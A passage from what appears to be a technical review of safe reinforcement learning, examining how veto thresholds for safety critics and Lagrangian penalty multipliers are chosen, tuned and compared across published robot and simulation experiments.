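3. USC then picks out the most uncertain examples and moves their scores towards a weighted average of the costs recorded for similar examples, in which closer neighbours count for more. A penalty discourages large changes in any one step.

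The printed formula for the second part appears to have the wrong sign. Minimising it as written would lower the scores of the random actions and raise the score of the recorded action, the opposite of the stated aim. Anyone reproducing the method should check the formula against the published code.

USC still has a veto threshold. When a proposed action scores above ε, the agent adds random noise to it to produce alternatives and executes whichever has the lowest score. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the task policy to stay within a cost budget.

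Bethell and colleagues compared USC with an ordinary safety critic and a conservative one on six simulated tasks. In the CarGoal tasks, a car drives to a goal among hazards, and in the CarButton tasks it has to press the right button. In FetchReach, a robot arm moves to a target, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit. They trained each method five times and then tested it in ten deployment runs, with these average results:

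| Task (cost budget) | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 7.57 / 4.80 | 7.21 / 2.00 | 7.19 / 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 11.48 / 31.20 | 9.44 / 27.00 | 9.48 / 20.20 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 2.63 / 0.00 | 3.96 / 7.90 | 6.41 / 15.90 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 0.11 / 0.00 | 6.33 / 14.10 | 8.51 / 13.60 |
| FetchReach (5) | 4.81 / 3.12 | 4.78 / 2.98 | 4.78 / 2.45 |
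| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 6.91 / 0.50 | 8.66 / 16.00 | 5.44 / 0.20 |

With the ordinary critic, the car in CarButton2 was extremely over-cautious. It never incurred any cost, but it never pressed the right button either. It succeeded in 80% of runs with the conservative critic and in all runs with USC. In CarButton1, the success rates were 50% with the ordinary critic, 70% with the conservative critic and 100% with USC. These results support the claim that USC lets the agent finish difficult tasks. They fit less well with the diagnosis behind USC, because the ordinary critic was more cautious than the conservative one in both tasks.

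Compared with the conservative critic, USC improved the trade-off between reward and cost in some tasks, but in others it only exchanged one for the other. In CarGoal2, it kept the reward about the same and cut the cost by a quarter. In CarButton1, it earned more reward but doubled the cost, and in HalfCheetah it earned less reward but greatly reduced the cost. Changing ε on the conservative critic might have produced changes like the last two. USC also exceeded its cost limit in four of the six tasks, and in CarGoal2 its cost was about four times the limit.

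Ten runs is a small sample for costs that vary this much. In CarGoal1, the reported spread is three times the average cost for both the conservative critic and USC. If the spread is a standard deviation, a ratio that high over ten runs is possible only if one run incurred all the cost and the other nine incurred none. The difference between 2.00 and 0.70 would then depend on a single run for each method.

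Bethell and colleagues' first headline figure is a reduction of about 40% in safety violations. The clearest basis for this is CarButton1, where the average cost during training was 6.01 for USC and 9.50 for an agent with no safety mechanism. The ordinary and conservative critics had slightly lower costs than USC in the same task, at 5.96 and 5.57. The second headline figure is an 83% reduction in the error of the critic's gradients, based on comparing USC with the ordinary critic in CarGoal2. This is good evidence that USC's scores change in the right places. On a separate measure of how well the scores distinguish hazardous areas from safe ones, the conservative critic did best, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for USC.

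Bethell and colleagues also tested USC without the third part of its training. Including that part lowered the deployment cost in every task. In the two CarGoal tasks it also raised the reward, so the critic had improved. In the button tasks and HalfCheetah it lowered the reward, which again looks like a move along the trade-off between reward and cost.

### How the metric picks the threshold

The best ε depends on how the designer combines successes and violations into a score. Thananjeyan and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each so that they never divide by zero. They tuned every method in their comparison to maximise this ratio. Suppose three thresholds give these invented results over 1,000 episodes:

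| | Strict ε | Middle ε | Loose ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 600 | 800 |
| Violations | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Successes per violation, with 1 added to each | 50.5 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| Successes minus violations | 99 | 580 | 700 |
| At most 3% of episodes fail | yes | yes | no |

The strict threshold has the best ratio, although the agent then completes the task in only a tenth of its episodes. The loose threshold is best by simple subtraction. The middle threshold gives the most successes if the designer caps failures at 3%. It also has the best weighted difference when one violation counts for more than 2.5 successes and fewer than about 26.

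An agent can score well on the ratio by doing very little. Nine successes without a violation give a ratio of 10, while 100 successes with ten violations give 9.2. The ratio is still useful for comparing methods with similar success rates, as was often the case in the Recovery RL experiments. Thananjeyan and colleagues also plot successes and violations separately. The separate plots matter for the block task with a moving obstacle, where Recovery RL completed the task less often than the best alternative but was safer.

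Their reward curves leave out episodes with a violation, so they measure how well the agent performs when nothing goes wrong. A loose threshold can look good on such a plot even if the agent fails often, because the average excludes the failures.

Metrics also differ in what they count as unsafe. In the trap mazes of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent fails only after spending 25 time steps inside traps, so an agent that spends 24 steps there in every episode never fails. Bethell and colleagues assign a cost of 0.2 per contact. Under that measure, the same behaviour would total 4.8 per episode, just inside a budget of 5.

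If episodes continue after a violation, the total number of unsafe steps also doesn't show how those steps are distributed. A robot that brushes a wall 20 separate times and one that stays pressed against it for 20 steps have the same total, but their longest runs of consecutive unsafe steps are 1 and 20. A stricter ε may prevent many of the brief contacts, but it does little for a robot that is already stuck, because every available action then scores high and the outcome depends on the fallback. The stricter threshold could therefore greatly reduce the total without shortening the longest run.

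The ranking can change between training and deployment. In CarButton1, the ordinary critic and USC had almost the same cost during training, 5.96 and 6.01. In deployment, the ordinary critic's cost fell to zero and USC's rose to 15.90, but USC completed the task twice as often.

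## How fixed thresholds are tuned and why results depend on them

After choosing a metric, a designer looks for the threshold that does best on it. Trying several values in deployment and counting the failures risks the harm the critic is meant to prevent, so researchers have searched in simulation, in a practice environment or on recorded data. For critics that estimate the probability of a violation, published fixed thresholds range from 0.05 to 0.65.

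### Where the published values come from

Srinivasan and colleagues tune both ε and the safety discount γ_risk during SQRL's practice phase, because they consider it unsafe to tune them on the new task. They choose the pair that performs best during practice and keep it for the new task. But the new task differs from practice in ways that affect risk. The walking robot has to go a third faster, in another test its feet meet 25% more friction, and the robot hand has to turn the cube 50% farther. A threshold that suited the practice task may be too strict or too loose for the new one, and the procedure doesn't allow for retuning it there.

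Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ_risk and ε separately for each task, on the same tasks they later used to compare methods. The table below lists their choices. The last two columns are calculated from those values. One applies the look-ahead formula, k < ln ε / ln γ_risk, and the other divides ε by γ_risk, assuming that no danger follows the next step.

| Task | Recovery policy | γ_risk | ε | Furthest certain failure that triggers a veto | Highest accepted chance of failing at the next step |
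|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | both forms | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 38% |
| Navigation 2 | both forms | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps | 31% |
| Maze | both forms | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 30% |
| Block task (Object Extraction) | model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 33% |
| Block task (Object Extraction) | model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 41% |
| Block task, moving obstacle | model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 41% |
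| Block task, moving obstacle | model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 29% |
| Maze from camera images | model-free | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps | 15% |
| Maze from camera images | model-based | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 8% |
| Physical robot, camera images | model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 9% |

The largest ε is seven times the smallest, but the look-ahead varies only between two and eight steps. This is because the search tended to pair a high threshold with a high discount, and their effects on the look-ahead partly cancel out. Copying ε from one task to another without its discount is therefore risky. With the 0.30 from Navigation 1 and the physical robot's discount of 0.55, the veto would catch an inevitable failure two steps ahead instead of five.

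In Navigation 1, the setting allows a 38% chance of failing at the next step, yet the agent almost never hit an obstacle, so few of its actions can have carried risks near that limit. The last column therefore does not predict how often the agent fails.

The more recent *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) sets its thresholds using recorded data. Shithil and Liu trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of the motherboard, and also tested two simulated tasks. Their critic produces a risk score and a measure of how little data supports that score, and the agent hands over to a recovery policy if either reaches its threshold. They set both thresholds before online learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and kept them fixed. The risk threshold was 0.44 for pulling a block from a stack, 0.61 for moving a nut onto a peg and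 0.65 for the USB task. They do not report the critic's discount, so these values cannot be converted into a look-ahead.

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), which was released with the SafeRL-Kit software, skips the search and uses a single limit of 0.1 for every method on six tasks. The paper calls the choice of limit "tricky" because a limit on discounted future cost does not translate simply into a limit on the cost at each step. It offers a bound to guide the choice. If the limit is at most e · γ_risk^T, then the expected cost is at most e at every step up to T steps ahead. This bound reverses the earlier conversion from a score to a chance of failure.

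### What it costs to check a threshold

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes fail at a given threshold, a designer needs 299 episodes without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If one episode fails, the designer needs 473 episodes in total. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

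Comparing two thresholds takes far more data. If the failure rate is 1% at one threshold and 2% at the other, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 2,300 episodes at each threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attempts at the USB task last up to 12 seconds, so 300 of them take up to an hour of robot time and the comparison takes up to 15 hours, not counting scene resets. Shithil and Liu trained each method on the robot for nine hours in total.

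The critic and the task policy also have to stay fixed during the check. If training continues afterwards, the result applies only to the earlier version of the system.

Recorded attempts take less effort to use, but they provide less information. Even if a critic catches all 50 failures in a calibration set, its true miss rate could be as high as 5.8% at the same confidence level. The recordings also can't be used to estimate how often the agent will fail, because the designer chose to make half of them failures.

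Few experiments on safety critics come close to these numbers for each threshold tested. Some of the apparent sensitivity or robustness to ε may therefore be due to chance. However, a small change in ε can have a large effect in at least four ways.

### How the discount magnifies a change

Lowering ε lengthens the look-ahead much more when the discount γ_risk is higher. Lowering ε from 0.15 to 0.05 lengthens it from 2.7 to 4.3 steps when γ_risk is 0.5, but from 37 to 58 steps when γ_risk is 0.95. In general, dividing ε by a factor f adds ln f / (−ln γ_risk) steps.

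A heavy vehicle may need 21 extra steps of warning. But if the critic estimates risk under a careless policy, the agent will also refuse actions that lead to dangers it would have had 50 steps to avoid.

With a low discount, lowering the threshold ε extends the look-ahead in jumps. When γ_risk is 0.5, a certain failure one, two, three or four steps ahead scores 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 or 0.063. Lowering ε from 0.24 to 0.13 therefore doesn't change how early the agent avoids a certain failure, but lowering it from 0.13 to 0.12 makes the agent avoid it one step earlier. The threshold for the physical robot in Recovery RL was very close to such a jump. At its discount of 0.55, a certain failure five steps ahead scores 0.0503, which is above the threshold of 0.05 but would be below a threshold of 0.051. A designer who tries only three or four thresholds could see a large effect or none, depending on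 where those values fall relative to the jumps.

Small changes to the discount can matter even more. With ε at 0.1, raising γ_risk from 0.95 to 0.99 extends the look-ahead from 45 to 229 steps, so the limit of 0.1 in SafeRL-Kit and the default of 0.1 in SQRL are hardly comparable. SafeRL-Kit describes its limit as a planning span of at least 100 steps, which requires a discount of about 0.977 or more for a failure that is certain to occur. With SQRL's default discount, the look-ahead is only six steps.

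A high discount also makes the veto more sensitive to errors in the score. When γ_risk is 0.95, a failure that is certain to occur scores 0.077 if it is 50 steps away and 0.060 if it is 55 steps away, so an error of 0.02 moves the veto by more than five steps. An error of that size seldom changes the decision when γ_risk is 0.5, because the scores at two and three steps differ by 0.125.

### Critic errors as large as the threshold

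A critic can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be too inaccurate for a threshold of 0.05. Suppose a large group of harmless actions should all score 0.02, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose too that continued training later shifts all of these scores up by 0.03. The share of harmless actions that the agent vetoes is then:

| Average score of the harmless actions | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 |
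|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 0.05, after the shift | 5% | 50% |

Before the shift, halving the threshold multiplies false vetoes by about 40. The shift also adds many more false vetoes at the stricter threshold, where the agent ends up refusing half of its harmless actions even though neither the threshold nor the environment has changed.

Shifts of this kind are likely because the correct score depends on a task policy that keeps changing. Some shifts also come from the design of the method. Thananjeyan and colleagues and Shithil and Liu train two critics and use the higher score. If the two critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, using the higher score raises the average by 0.017, about a third of a threshold of 0.05.

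Changes in the surroundings have a similar effect. Shithil and Liu tested an ordinary SQRL-style critic on attempts made under familiar conditions and under changed ones. In simulation they altered the appearance and layout of the task, and on the real robot they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Its error rates over whole attempts were:

| Task | Failures missed: familiar / changed | Safe attempts flagged: familiar / changed |
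|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack | 23% / 39% | 7% / 29% |
| Moving a nut onto a peg | 77% / 62% | 19% / 41% |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 42% / 49% | 19% / 35% |

False alarms roughly doubled in two tasks and quadrupled in the other. In the nut task, the critic missed fewer failures under changed conditions, but only because it flagged more attempts overall, both safe and failed. It flagged 38% of the failures and 41% of the safe attempts, so its warnings did not help tell them apart.

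SEVI's second threshold, on uncertainty, is meant for this situation. It kept false alarms at 12% or less in the block and USB tasks under changed conditions. But the share of failures that SEVI missed in the USB task rose from 18% to 43%, which calibrating the thresholds under familiar conditions would not have revealed.

An older experiment, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), tested what happens when a veto relies on a single network. It trained a simulated robot with two policies: a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting position. Before each action, the reset policy's critic estimates how well the robot could get back afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. A high estimate is good here, so raising Q_min makes the rule stricter. If the reset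 policy repeatedly fails, a person would have to step in, which the paper calls a hard reset.

Eysenbach and colleagues varied the number of critic networks from 1 to 50 in a task where a robot arm pushes a puck. With one network, the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. With more networks, it solved the task with somewhat fewer resets. They had expected a single network's bias to cause trouble, and the result supports that expectation. It also shows that a poor critic can be both too strict and too lax in the same training run.

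### Errors that never get corrected

If the critic misses a violation, further training on the stored outcome raises the action's score. But if it vetoes a safe action, the data contain only the outcome of the fallback, so there is no evidence that the vetoed action's score was too high.

Suppose an action's correct score is 0.02, but the agent fell by chance the second time it tried the action, which left the critic's score at 0.12. With ε at 0.15, the agent keeps using the action, almost always without harm, and the score drifts down towards 0.02. With ε at 0.1, the agent never uses it again, and the score stays at 0.12 unless experience with similar actions brings it down. A difference of 0.05 in the threshold can therefore have a lasting effect on which actions the agent can use. In another run, the early fall might not happen, which makes it harder to tell the effect of the threshold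 from the effect of the random seed.

SQRL's over-pessimistic critic early in training was a case of this. SQRL addressed it by drawing the next action in the recursion from the unfiltered task policy. If that action were chosen with the veto applied, a wrong score could influence the target meant to correct it. But this change does not supply the missing outcomes of vetoed actions. The unfiltered policy is also likely to be riskier, which by itself would push the scores up.

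Other parts of SQRL address the critic's training data more directly. During practice, the agent tries actions that the critic scores just under ε. Srinivasan and colleagues also train the critic on a small, separate store of recent episodes, which leaves out the reckless behaviour of early policies. In a test on the walking robot, the agent earned considerably more reward on the new task when the critic kept learning online, which they attribute to the critic being less pessimistic.

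A veto can also generate useful data if the fallback policy practises from the point where the agent stopped. Eysenbach and colleagues show this with a robot that has to insert a peg in a hole. They trained the reset policy to insert the peg and the forward policy to pull it out. The robot starts with the peg in the hole and stops removing it when the critic's value for putting it back falls below Q_min. The reset policy then practises inserting the peg from a position at the edge of its ability. As it improves, the robot can get further from the hole before it stops, even though Q_min stays the same. An agent trained only to insert the peg, without these gradually harder starts, never learned the task.

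### When a stricter threshold closes the only route

Most changes in ε add or remove a few options, but a small change can make the task impossible if the goal lies beyond a risky step. Suppose every route to the goal leads through a doorway where the safest action scores 0.12. The agent can learn to go through with ε at 0.13, but at 0.11 it always turns back and never earns the reward. The choice of ε between 0.13 and 0.3 might hardly matter. The lava pits in SQRL's navigation test were a milder case because the agent could go around them.

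Occasional false vetoes can also block a long route. If a route needs ten of the harmless actions from the earlier example in a row, and the critic's errors are independent, the agent completes it without a veto 96% of the time with ε at 0.1, but only 18% of the time with ε at 0.05. Resampling would reduce this effect, but a recovery policy that moves the agent back towards the start would make it worse.

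Eysenbach and colleagues observed such a failure in a small grid world. They compared three rules, under which the agent stopped if all of several critics' scores were below Q_min, if their average was, or if any one of them was. Only the first rule let the agent explore efficiently. Under the other two, the agent failed to solve the task once Q_min was too high. The choice of rule made little difference in the simulated robot tasks, perhaps because networks generalise better across continuous positions than a table does across separate squares.

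Raising a relative threshold, which always allows the safest action, has a milder effect than raising an absolute one. In an example from the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the best action has a 75% chance of avoiding danger and the threshold is 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.76 makes an absolute rule block every action, while a relative rule raises the lowest permitted chance from 45% to 57%.

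Even if the route stays open, the agent can get stuck in front of it. The recovery policy moves the agent back until the next proposal scores just below ε, then the task policy heads for the same place and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness of recovery methods, and Shithil and Liu report repeated switching early in training. One solution is to use two thresholds, so that the recovery policy takes control at one level and the task policy takes it back at another. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses two thresholds, and values of 70 and 30 on the paper's own scale gave the best balance between safety and the share of the environment explored.

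### What happened when researchers varied the threshold

The experiments in *Leave no Trace* suggest that a stricter threshold can reduce hard resets with little loss in task performance. In a simple grid world, raising the threshold, Q_min, from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The score in this task is the probability that a reset will succeed, so a threshold of 0.4 requires an estimated success chance of at least 40%. In the robot tasks, the score is a discounted sum of rewards that can approach 100. Raising Q_min to 80 in the puck task cut hard resets by 33%, and the robot earned almost the same reward.

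These results come from 10 random seeds in the grid world and 5 in the robot tasks. For the robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues report the median over only the seeds that solved the task. In most experiments, all of them did. In the others, the median excludes any run in which the robot was too cautious to learn, which hides the main danger of a strict threshold.

The best-known evidence that ε needs little tuning comes from Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues varied ε in the block task and ran each setting ten times. With γ_risk fixed, the agent kept violations fairly low and still completed the task over a range of values. In similar tests of three rival methods, results depended more on the setting being varied, which was a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward in one method and a weight λ on the critic's score in the other two.

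This is useful evidence, but the block task made the result more likely. Nearly all violations there were failed recoveries, so there were few missed violations for a lower ε to prevent. A test on the physical robot, where every violation was a missed one, could have turned out differently. Holding γ_risk fixed also limits the effect of changing ε. At a discount of 0.85, for instance, moving ε from 0.25 to 0.35 shortens the look-ahead only from eight steps to six.

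Sensitivity to ε is also hard to compare with sensitivity to λ, because ε lies between 0 and 1 while λ has no upper limit. The λ values that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for the competing methods range from 10 to 5,000 across the tasks. How sensitive a method looks depends on how much one changes its setting, and there is no natural way to match a step in ε with a step in λ.

The tuning order may also have made the comparison unfair. Thananjeyan and colleagues first chose γ_risk and ε to suit Recovery RL. They then used the same values for the comparison methods, so that every method would train the same critic, and tuned λ for those methods. But in a purely Lagrangian method, ε limits the policy's average risk and doesn't veto actions. A value of 0.25 can work well as a trigger for a recovery policy and still be a loose limit on average risk. The comparison methods might have had fewer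 violations if ε had been tuned for them, though they did benefit from what Thananjeyan and colleagues describe as heavy tuning of λ.

The settings differed in the block task, where the competing methods and the model-free form of Recovery RL used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, while the model-based form used 0.85 and 0.35. Part of the model-based form's advantage could therefore come from its critic's longer horizon rather than from its planning.

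In SafeRL-Kit, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same limit in every task and trained each one with five random seeds. The table shows the average share of training steps with a violation for Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method and an agent that ignores safety.

| Task | Recovery RL | Lagrangian method | No safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot under a speed limit | 8.3% | 8.0% | 62.6% |
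| Balancing a pole without fast rotation | 16.6% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| Drone following a path inside a boundary | 25.1% | 12.2% | 42.2% |
| Moving to a goal among hazards | 6.4% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past another | 6.2% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Driving in traffic | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.2% |

Recovery RL did worse than the Lagrangian method on four tasks, about the same on one and better on one. It had beaten the Lagrangian methods in all of Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments. The lack of tuning for each task may explain part of the reversal, but the tasks, the measure of success and the underlying learning algorithm also differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's weak results mainly to errors in the critic's estimates.

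A rough calculation supports them. After training, the four-legged robot with Recovery RL still broke the speed limit in 15% of its steps. Episodes in this task continue after a violation, so the critic should estimate a discounted count of violations. At a discount of 0.977, the lowest that fits the stated planning span, a steady violation rate of 15% gives a score of about 6.6, or 66 times the veto threshold of 0.1. Either the critic's scores were far too low or the recovery policy could not slow the robot down. In both cases, raising the threshold to 0.2 would probably have changed little.

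Zhang and colleagues show that a single threshold of 0.1 can serve for six tasks, with good results for some methods and poor results for others. They conclude that methods of this type are robust to this value, but their sensitivity tests vary other settings, such as the size of a penalty and the number of steps used to correct an unsafe action.

In tests from 2026, Shithil and Liu varied the thresholds themselves, but moved both of SEVI's thresholds only 20% up and down. The success rate changed by less than 8% in the block task, 9% in the nut task and 5% in the USB task. They present this effect as small, but it could be large enough to remove SEVI's lead over the version with an SQRL-style critic in the block task (81% against 75%) or the nut task (67% against 61%). It could not remove SEVI's larger lead in the USB task (83% against 68%).

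They do not report how the same changes affected unsafe events, which the thresholds are meant to control. A steady success rate does not show that the number of unsafe events also stayed steady. In the USB task, the agent without a safety mechanism succeeded about as often as the one with the SQRL-style critic (71% against 68%), but had 56 unsafe events per training run instead of 35.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) measured harm in a test on blood-glucose control. Its controller rejects actions whose predicted risk exceeds a limit, set to 0.25 by default. Lower limits made the controller more cautious, while higher ones let riskier actions through and could substantially increase the time that blood glucose spent below 70 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The controller also subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from the reward.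 Increasing the weight of that penalty generally made the controller more cautious too, but neither reward nor safety changed steadily in one direction.

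## Lagrangian methods: adjusting a penalty to meet the threshold

Designers rarely know in advance which penalty weight will keep risk at an acceptable level. In Lagrangian methods, the designer instead sets a limit ε on the critic's average score. The training procedure then raises or lowers the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier λ, to bring the average to that limit.

### From a limit to a price

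The designer wants the highest return among all policies that satisfy

mean Q_C(s,a) ≤ ε.

The mean covers the states in a batch of training data and the actions the task policy would choose there. The method folds this limit into a single objective:

L = return − λ · (mean Q_C − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

To see why this works, imagine an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If the mean score is above ε, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the mean is below ε, the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those whose mean score does not exceed ε.

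Training reverses the order, looking for the best policy at a given λ and then adjusting λ. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof from 2019 that this reversal loses nothing in principle. In practice, the procedure alternates between two steps:

1. In the policy step, λ stays fixed while the task policy improves on return − λ · mean Q_C.
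2. In the dual update, the policy stays fixed and λ changes: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (mean Q_C − ε)), where η is a step size.

The threshold ε is fixed. The term λ · ε is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the policy step, and ε affects the policy only through λ.

The multiplier λ sets how much extra return an action needs to make up for a higher critic score. If λ is 5, an action that scores 0.02 higher than another has to bring in 0.1 more return to be worth choosing. The method has no veto, so a large enough return can outweigh any score. After training, λ usually has no further role, and the agent acts on what it has learned.

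### Five updates of the multiplier

Suppose ε is 0.1, η is 10 and λ starts at 0. The mean risks below are invented.

| Update | Mean risk | Mean risk − ε | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.8 | 4.2 |

By the fourth update the policy meets the limit, but λ is still 5.0. After the fifth, the mean risk is 20% of the limit, yet the penalty is still higher than it was after the first update, when the risk was four times the limit. The agent is now giving up reward to be safer than the designer requires.

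This happens because λ is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the risk falls back to the limit. The mean risk cannot drop below 0, so one update can lower λ by at most η · ε, which is 1 in this example, but can raise it by as much as 9. λ will take at least five more updates to fall from 4.2 to 0. If ε were 0.01, each update could lower λ by at most 0.1, so a stricter limit makes an excessive penalty last longer.

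The same delay also causes trouble when λ is falling. The policy returns to risky actions that earn more reward, and λ keeps falling until the mean risk passes the limit again, so the penalty is weakest just as the policy starts to break the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a training run in which cost and multiplier oscillate throughout, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. They also note that convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

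The multiplier in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a path like the one in the table. In the navigation and speed-limit tasks, it peaks on average within the first three episodes and then declines slowly.

### How loose a limit on the mean can be

A limit on the mean score can allow a few very dangerous actions if many others are safe, and discounting weakens the limit further. In an episode that ends in a violation, the last action scores γ_risk, the one before it scores γ_risk squared, and so on, so the scores add up to at most γ_risk / (1 − γ_risk). If the failure depends on chance, the individual scores differ, but their average total has the same bound.

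With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the total is at most 2.33. A robot that falls after 100 steps in every episode therefore has a mean score of about 0.023, well below a limit of 0.1, so the dual update would lower λ to zero. The same is true of any policy that lasts more than 23 steps on average before it fails.

A higher discount factor makes the limit stricter. With γ_risk at 0.95 and episodes of 40 steps, a policy that always fails at the end has a mean score of 0.41, close to the first value in the worked example. A limit of 0.1 then allows failure in about a quarter of episodes.

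This calculation assumes that the critic is exact and that the states come from the current policy. A pessimistic critic or stored data from an earlier, more reckless policy raises the mean, so in practice λ may stay above zero where the calculation gives zero.

Stooke et al. and Spoor et al. avoid the problem by limiting the measured cost per episode instead of a critic's score. This also keeps λ from depending on the critic's accuracy. If a critic underestimates a danger, an update based on its score leaves λ too low until further training corrects the critic. But measured costs arrive only after the harm and vary a lot from one batch of episodes to the next.

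### Damping the swings with PID control

Stooke and colleagues recognised the dual update as a standard device from control engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and engineers usually add two more terms to make it a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂),

where Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the plain dual update with K_I as its step size.

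The proportional term responds to the current risk, adding to the penalty while the risk is over the limit and subtracting from it once the policy is safer than required. The next table applies this term to the worked example, with K_I and K_P both set to 10, and adds a sixth update in which the risk starts to rise again. The table uses the same risks for both rules, although in practice a stronger early penalty would change them.

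| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| λ, integral term only | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| λ, with proportional term | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

With the proportional term, λ starts higher, peaks one update earlier and falls faster. At the sixth update it is already rising again, while the plain multiplier is still falling.

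The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising. With K_D at 10, the rise in risk from 0.02 to 0.07 adds another 0.5 to the penalty, although the policy is still within the limit. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it does not hinder improvement. The integral term is still needed to maintain the penalty when the cost stays at the limit, because the other two terms are then zero.

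Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots incur costs by touching hazards. With a twelve-jointed, four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the plain update produced large swings in cost at limits from 50 to 200 per episode. Adding a proportional term damped the swings. In four tasks, the proportional term also reduced the total excess cost over training for every K_I below 0.1, so K_I needed less precise tuning. They ran each setting four times.

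A larger K_I alone can also remove the swings, but it lowers reward. At a K_I of 0.1, the multiplier λ jumped between its extremes, so the agent at times learned almost nothing about the task. The more moderate controller with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady and achieved higher reward. In one of the button experiments, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

Stooke and colleagues make two further changes to deal with scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the right λ and K values ten times larger too, so they rescale the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. The two parts then have equal influence when λ is 1. With this change, learning in a simple navigation task was almost identical whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause drastic changes to the policy.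 In the worked example, where λ is 4.2, risk gets 81% of the weight and reward gets 19%.

Later results are less clear. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes both versions as prone to oscillation and sensitive to their settings. It replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, a related technique from engineering, and reports up to 74% fewer violations, though this best-case figure doesn't show the typical gain.

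### One multiplier for each state

For their Lagrangian comparison method, Thananjeyan and colleagues write a constraint that the average score of the policy's actions should be at most ε in each state s. But they use a single λ for all states, so its updates can depend only on the average across a batch. λ falls whenever that average is below ε, even if the policy far exceeds the limit in a few states.

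A state-dependent multiplier λ(s) solves this by giving each state its own penalty weight. There are too many states to store a separate number for each, so a neural network computes λ(s) from the state. Training raises λ(s) where the score exceeds ε and lowers it elsewhere. The penalty can then grow in the few dangerous states and disappear in the rest, where the agent is free to pursue reward.

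Using a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state creates new difficulties. If every action in a state scores above ε, no policy can meet the limit there, and λ(s) keeps growing unless the designer caps it. The network also has to generalise from states it has seen to similar ones, so it can assign a large multiplier to safe states and fail to assign one to dangerous states that are rarely visited.

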